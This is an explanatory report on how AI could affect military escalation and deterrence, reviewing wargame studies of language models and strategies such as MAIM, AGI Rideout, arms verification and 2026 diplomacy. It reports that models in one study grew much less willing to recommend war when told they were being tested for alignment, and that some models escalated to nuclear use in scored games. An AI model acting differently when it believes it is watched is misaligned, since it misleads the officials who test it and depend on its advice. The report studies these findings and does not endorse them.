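There are two further reasons to treat the 95 per cent figure with caution. First, it covers every game with an action at or above the level of a tactical strike. Two of the higher steps are only threats against cities, so the figure may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Second, it is a share of games rather than of decisions. An average game lasted almost 16 turns, which gave the two sides about 31 decisions in total. If each decision had a 9 per cent chance of crossing the line, independently of the others, about 95 per cent of games would cross it.

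Payne also warns that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of a scenario's content, because the scenarios about regime survival and an imminent first strike all had deadlines. With only 21 games, he cannot say much about any one pair of models. His results show that current models will escalate to nuclear weapons in a game that rewards it, but are much weaker evidence that the models prefer escalation or would recommend it to a real government.

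### Larger tests of newer models

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, removed the scoring. They gave eight models 9,514 versions of 151 scenarios written by experts and asked each question five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose among no escalation, conventional threats or force, and nuclear threats or force.

Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the difference from Payne's results cannot come entirely from the choice of models. Part of the difference arises because small risks add up over repeated decisions. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision would use them at least once in nearly half of all games with 31 decisions. The rest probably comes from the scoring, the pressure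 in the prompts and the way each side's moves provoked the other.

Three of the eight models chose nuclear threats or use 4 to 8 percentage points more often when given added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike. The country being advised mattered more. Averaged over all the models, the rate was 31 per cent for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. The models may have learned this difference from what people write about the two countries. It is not necessarily a mistake, since a weak state may have more reason to make nuclear threats.

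The answers were also inconsistent. Asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option on some attempts but not on others. An official who asked only once would not know whether the model would give the same answer again. Jensen and colleagues collected no answers from human experts, so their study cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than people.

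*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives some support to the argument that a military lead tempts the side that has it to attack. Chupilkin asked 20 language models to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to start a war to force another government to change its policy. He set each of five factors to "low" or "high": the probability of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model judged all 32 combinations ten times.

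The average score was about 21, so the models mostly leaned against recommending war. But the probability of success influenced 17 of the 20 models more than any other factor, including the number of civilian deaths. This probability corresponds to q, the attacker's estimate of its chance of winning, in the earlier deterrence calculation. A model given an inflated estimate of its own side's drones would presumably be more likely to recommend war. However, the prompt described no particular enemy and no retaliation, so it left out most of what deters a real government.

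Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one sentence added at the start, "You are tested for alignment with human values". The average score dropped from about 21 to 7, and all 20 models became less willing to fight. Civilian deaths were now the largest influence for 12 models, mainly because the chance of success mattered less. A defence ministry that tests a model before buying it may therefore see more caution than the model will show in use.

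### Models and people in the same crisis

Few of the newer studies compare models directly with people. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and lists of actions that groups of American university students had received in four simulations. Three of the simulations were about international crises, over Taiwan, the Arctic and the Middle East, and the fourth was about a wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second.

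Each list had three to six actions, so random picks would have matched the students' choices between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. By the second round, then, the models predicted those choices hardly better than chance. Both groups moved to more severe actions as the crises went on, and the models' justifications were mostly in the language of cooperation and stability. Officials could find it hard to judge advice that recommends harsher measures in those terms. But students are a poor guide to what ministers would do, and the second round covered only 45 decisions.

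NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic crisis game in which players from NATO countries faced a Russian side run by AI. The AI kept up effective pressure on the human players throughout. Its designers had assigned weights to Russia's priorities and set limits on escalation, so its choices partly reflect their assumptions about Russia.

### What a direct test would need

None of these studies tested whether two sides fight when one is told that it leads in autonomous weapons and the other that it trails. The nearest are the cyber game, in which confidence did more harm than fear, and Chupilkin's experiment, in which better odds made models more willing to attack. Neither lets two sides with conflicting estimates try to reach a settlement, which is where the danger of a misjudged lead should appear. The evidence on how a losing side behaves comes from Payne's deadline games,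 in which much of the desperation came from the prompts. The surveys by Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people respond to an automated nuclear threat, but not what would lead a government to make one.

A direct test could use the four situations from the earlier table of real and imagined leads. In each game, two teams would receive intelligence reports matching one of the situations and could then negotiate, arm or attack. If war broke out in 40 per cent of games in one situation and 20 per cent in another, researchers would need about 80 games in each situation to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The full test would therefore need about 320 games and 640 teams, which is more teams than the cyber game had individual players (580). Language models could play that many games in a day, but nobody yet knows how closely their choices resemble those of a frightened or overconfident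 government.

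## Ways to keep a credible response on both sides

Governments have to decide on weapons and treaties long before anyone runs such a test. A useful remedy leaves both rivals able to respond to an attack and makes this clear to both. Anything that protects only one side may frighten the other into striking or arming.

### Forces that survive and defences that can wait

A government can build shelters and extra bases without anyone's agreement. In the version of Schelling's game with a 33 per cent threshold, a state expected to lose 20 in a war it started, 100 if its rival struck first and 60 if both struck together. If both sides put their drones and aircraft in concrete shelters, a surprise attack destroys less, so the attacker loses 40 instead of 20 and the victim loses 80 instead of 100. The threshold rises to 40/60, or 67 per cent, even though neither government trusts the other more.

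Shelters help less if two swarms are already within reach of each other. In the earlier example from Lanchester's equations, a side that destroyed 300 of 1,000 enemy drones on the ground won the battle with about 714 left. If shelters cut the first losses to 50, the attacker still wins with about 312 left, because a small advantage in numbers grows as the fight goes on. Distance helps more than shelters, because the other side has time to launch its own drones if the attacker's need an hour to arrive.

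Some defences, such as minefields and interceptor drones with a range of a few kilometres, work just as well for a government that waits. Long-range drones that protect a country by destroying enemy launchers work best early, while the launchers are still full, so a state that relies on them has to act quickly in a crisis even if it doesn't want to conquer anyone. Software rules can also give a government more time. It might let its swarms shoot down incoming drones automatically but require a human order before the swarms cross a border. A false alarm would then waste some interceptors instead of starting a war. The rule prevents accidents but doesn't reassure the rival, who cannot see it.

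Nuclear forces remain the most important response to protect. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even AGI would not make a disarming strike reliable against a nuclear power that had prepared for one. The defender could use decoys, move its forces, disconnect its command computers from outside networks, and add other ways to deliver its warheads. He concludes that even a state with an enormous conventional lead could not safely invade such a rival.

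That is more comforting for Russia than for North Korea. If vulnerable states do automate their forces and launch early, the United States might be safer with a North Korea that felt more confident in its own deterrent. Few American politicians would welcome that conclusion, and they could reasonably object that a more confident North Korea might also take more risks with its conventional forces.

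States can also promise to leave certain targets alone. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, even in years when they came close to war. But the agreement covers reactors and fuel plants, not missile bases, so it does little to protect either country's ability to retaliate.

A promise between the United States and China not to attack nuclear command systems would address a more serious danger, but it would be harder to keep because China uses some of the same transmitters and bases for conventional forces. The United States would be giving up good military targets, and China would have a motive to place more conventional equipment at the protected sites. China could separate its nuclear and conventional forces at some expense, but it would then have to tell the United States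 which sites were nuclear so that American targeting software could avoid them. A government that fears a disarming strike would be reluctant to share that list.

### The case for superiority

Many American officials would rather rely on a lead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American AI laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

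The best argument for superiority is that nobody knows how to maintain a balance in military AI when they cannot measure it. A state that aims for equality may fall behind without noticing, and a rival that wants to conquer a neighbour will not copy its restraint. Aiming to be well ahead leaves a margin for error. It can also protect third countries. American forces that could sink an invasion fleet might save Taiwan from invasion, while the ability of the United States and China to destroy each other's cities does not do so by itself. A leading state that shows restraint may also keep the peace more easily than two equals, as in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model.

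The rival, however, cannot be sure that the leader's aims will stay modest. In 2002 the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences. It then built 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which it said were for missiles from countries such as North Korea. Russia had far more warheads than these interceptors could stop. Yet in March 2018 President Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Poseidon torpedo and several other new weapons as his answer to American missile defence. He may have wanted them anyway, but Russian planners would understandably worry less about 44 interceptors than about what the United States might build next.

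Both sides can keep a credible response when one has military superiority, if the leader does not threaten its rival's nuclear forces. For example, the United States could prepare to defeat an invasion of Taiwan without trying to track every Chinese mobile missile. But the same satellites and software would help with both tasks, so China would have to trust that the United States was not using them to track its missiles. China would probably build more missiles instead, as it is already doing. This policy is also open to at most one of the two governments, since they cannot both be ahead.

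### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) assume that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. They conclude that other states would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that a government that knew this would not attempt it. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

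The sabotage would start with spying. Insiders or hackers might then secretly spoil a model's training, for instance by tampering with its data. If that failed, a state could openly use cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. As a last resort it could bomb the building, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. They think MAIM already describes the great powers' situation, because data centres are large, exposed and very expensive to bury.

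"Superintelligence Strategy" suggests ways to make the threat of attacks on rival AI projects less dangerous. Governments should explain in advance which projects they would attack and how far they would go. They should build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a project breaks the rules, could show that ordinary commercial work was harmless.

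*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a response by three RAND researchers (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), argues that there is no obvious point at which a state should attack. Mazarr restated and extended the criticism in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and colleagues single out the moment when AI systems begin to carry out AI research by themselves, each generation building the next. But Mazarr expects superintelligence to come from "a thousand incremental steps", in some fields much sooner than in others. A laboratory that automates a little more of its research every month may never cross a line that outsiders can see.

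Uncertainty about a rival's progress makes an unclear red line worse. Suppose spies can predict a rival's breakthrough only to within four months either way. To be sure of acting in time, a government has to attack four months before the expected date. If the breakthrough would have come four months after that date, the attack is eight months early, and in that time the project might have failed or the two sides might have reached a deal. Hendrycks and colleagues hope espionage and inspections would narrow the uncertainty. That might work, but each laboratory has commercial as well as military reasons to keep out spies and inspectors.

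The RAND researchers also doubt that either country could carry out the threat, arguing that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Quiet sabotage avoids that problem, but it may only delay a project, and the victim could respond by hiding its work better. A state might also hope to finish before anyone stopped it and then use its new system to block the attack, so the threat could encourage the race it is meant to prevent. Rehman and colleagues expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

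Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in *AI deterrence is our best option* (2025). They start from the premise that capable states would probably threaten sabotage even if no one recommended it, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also treats the argument as a forecast of what great powers will do. Root's model of mutual sabotage gives this forecast some support.

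MAIM is quite plausible as a forecast about hacking and spying, but much less convincing as a way to keep the peace. Mazarr points out that it reverses the logic of the Cold War, since mutual assured destruction worked because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival finishes the project. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres would also leave its nuclear weapons intact, so a government considering it would have to expect retaliation. If that prospect held the government back, its threat would not stop the project.

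### Riding out the transition

In nuclear strategy, to "ride out" an attack means to absorb it before responding, which a state can do only if enough of its forces survive. Frelinger and Mueller borrowed the term for AGI Rideout, the strategy they published at RAND in April 2026. They think the greatest danger comes from an all-out race, which governments enter because they expect the first country with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy therefore relies on resilience and on countering a rival's new weapons, without holding back American research.

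Spreading computing power across more sites is one way to make the AI industry more resilient. If a country's capacity is split equally among four data centres, an attack that destroys three of them leaves 25 per cent, but if it is split equally among forty, losing three leaves 92.5 per cent. The attacker would then have much less reason to attack. However, companies concentrate their computers partly for cheap power and fast connections between chips, so somebody would have to pay for the extra sites.

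Mueller's earlier chapter for Kreps and colleagues compares several ways to prevent attacks on AI projects. A government can protect the projects, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival, for example by sharing technology. Threats work badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Protection doesn't require knowing who the attacker is, which is an argument for Rideout over MAIM.

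Mazarr's separate plan, Resilient Equilibrium, would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He also wants better intelligence on Chinese AI, enough American investment to keep the country from falling decisively behind, and above all a society that can withstand attacks on its power grids, computer networks and public health. This is partly because he expects most of the harm to come from terrorists, criminals and loss of control, which threats between great powers would do little to stop.

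Supporters of MAIM could object that resilience would favour the winner if superintelligence arrived suddenly and gave its owner complete military dominance. Hardened data centres would protect the winner's project and take away its rivals' last chance to stop it, and the rivals' surviving power stations would do little to help them. If progress is gradual, as Mazarr expects, neither side needs to attack the other's AI projects, and resilience gives both time to adapt. So the choice between the two strategies depends mostly on how suddenly a lead could become decisive. Mazarr accepts that leaders who believed in a sudden transition might be tempted to attack even if they were wrong.

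Rideout is also an American strategy, and protecting American data centres does not reassure China. Both sides would feel able to wait only if the United States accepted that Chinese AI projects and forces were hard to destroy as well.

### Why autonomy is hard to verify

An agreement to limit autonomous weapons could reassure both sides if each could verify that the other was complying. Inspectors can measure a missile or count its warheads, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Autonomy is harder to verify because the only difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a software setting. The owner could change that setting the day after inspectors confirmed that each drone needed a human order to fire.

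Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the information a state must reveal to prove it is complying with an arms control agreement may also help a rival attack it. Arms control is possible only where inspections can satisfy one side without endangering the other. They find this problem in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991.

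Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons by the end of 1991 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors, partly because it feared they were helping the United States find targets. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998. Press reports soon revealed that American intelligence had used the inspections to listen in on Saddam Hussein's security services.

A hypothetical example shows why autonomous weapons are a hard case for arms control. Suppose state A will sign a treaty only if it has at least a 70 per cent chance of catching a violation, and state B will sign only if inspections expose no more than 30 per cent of its forces to attack.

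| What A inspects | Chance of catching a violation | Share of B's forces newly exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos, by satellite | 90% | 0%, because A already knows where they are |
| Drones at declared bases | 20% | 10% |
| Drone bases and factories, without warning | 50% | 40% |
| Drone software and control networks | 90% | 80% |

Counting silos by satellite is the only method that satisfies both states. If A could read the software, it would learn whether the drones were autonomous, but it would also learn how to jam or deceive them. B would then lose part of its ability to respond, which the treaty was supposed to protect.

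Altmann and Sauer suggest checking how a state has used its weapons instead of what the weapons could do. Their proposal builds on earlier work by Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud. Each time a weapon attacked, its owner would record what the sensors detected, what the operator saw and when the operator gave the order. The owner would then convert the record into a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one character of the original. The owner would keep the record secret but give the hash to an international body. If another state later questioned an attack, that body could ask for the record of that attack only and use the hash to check whether anyone had altered it.

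This reveals far less than reading the software, so it partly solves Coe and Vaynman's problem. It would also help after an accidental clash, when both governments want to know who gave the order. But a state could falsify a record before making the hash, or deny that the weapon was its own. An operator who approved 200 targets in a minute without looking at them would still leave a valid record. And because the checks concern past attacks, a government could obey the rules for years while keeping an autonomous mode in reserve for a surprise attack. Secure records are therefore better at discouraging careless use than at removing the fear of a first strike.

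In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so alike that inspectors would have to look into a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would make military AI recognisable through special hardware, digital watermarks or common safety procedures. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing access to large markets. This could make later agreements easier to check, but it would not show whether a drone that everyone recognises as military still needs a human order to fire, and a state with a secret programme would leave out the watermark.

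### Hotlines and incident agreements

Agreements about behaviour are easier to check than agreements about software. During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other at sea. In 1972 the two governments agreed that their ships would stay clear of each other's formations and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other. Their naval officers met every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit weapons or require inspectors, because any captain could see whether the other ship was keeping its distance. Most accounts credit it with reducing dangerous encounters, although Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in 1988.

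In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It could require drones to stay a certain distance from foreign warships, or forbid them to fly towards a ship as though attacking it. Neither side would have to reveal its software or give up any of its ability to retaliate. But the rules would mostly prevent accidents, because a government that had decided to attack would ignore them.

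Hotlines help when something has already gone wrong. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after slow communication made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In June 1967, President Johnson used it to explain that American aircraft flying towards Egypt were going to help the *Liberty*, an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked. Without the message, Soviet leaders might have thought the United States was joining the Six-Day War.

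A hotline helps only if the other side answers and believes the message. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Even when a call is answered, the message may not be convincing. Suppose a swarm has sunk a patrol boat, and the boat's government thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Blaming a software fault proves nothing, because an attacker would say the same. Grounding the rest of the swarm is more convincing. If nine in ten governments would do that after an accident and only one in ten during an attack, then a government that sees the swarm grounded should raise its estimate that the sinking was an accident from 50 to 90 per cent.

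A telephone call can affect whether governments keep fighting after two swarms have fought, but it cannot stop a swarm fight that lasts a few seconds.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither military is known to have wanted anything else, so the promise required little of either side. It did not provide for inspections or define human control. It also did not cover software that warns leaders of an attack or advises them how to respond, so a president who launched missiles because a faulty program reported incoming warheads would not have broken it.

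In September 2026, President Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are almost the same except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither wording mentions weapons, so it is unclear whether a clash between drones would count as an incident. Both governments expected another exchange by the end of November. In November, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. As of early December, there appears to be no public confirmation that the exchange took place or that the channel is working.

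Governments may also have little information to share through the channel. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal body for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies but divides the supervision of AI among several agencies. Armed forces can report their own accidents without any such law, if their governments let them.

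After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. That would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the agreement appears in none of the written statements from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Even a well-defined agreement would leave the main danger in place, because a frightened or overconfident leader could order a first strike without violating it.

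On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. New START had expired in February without an agreed successor, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. The three governments have therefore reaffirmed that they accept mutual vulnerability, but the United States and Russia no longer have the treaty that helped them verify it.

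The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. They took place at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a treaty, and around 100 states supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The last attempt to agree on a mandate failed on 21 November because of Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

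The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. Those states could in principle write a treaty in a forum where Russia and the United States had no veto, but neither country would have to join it.

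The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Such rules could save many lives and make accidental clashes less likely. They would do less to prevent surprise attacks, in which the most valuable targets are parked bombers, radars and missile launchers. A predictable swarm that attacks only machines could remain legal under the treaty and still destroy much of a country's ability to respond, unless the restrictions also limited how many of these weapons a state could keep within reach of its rival.
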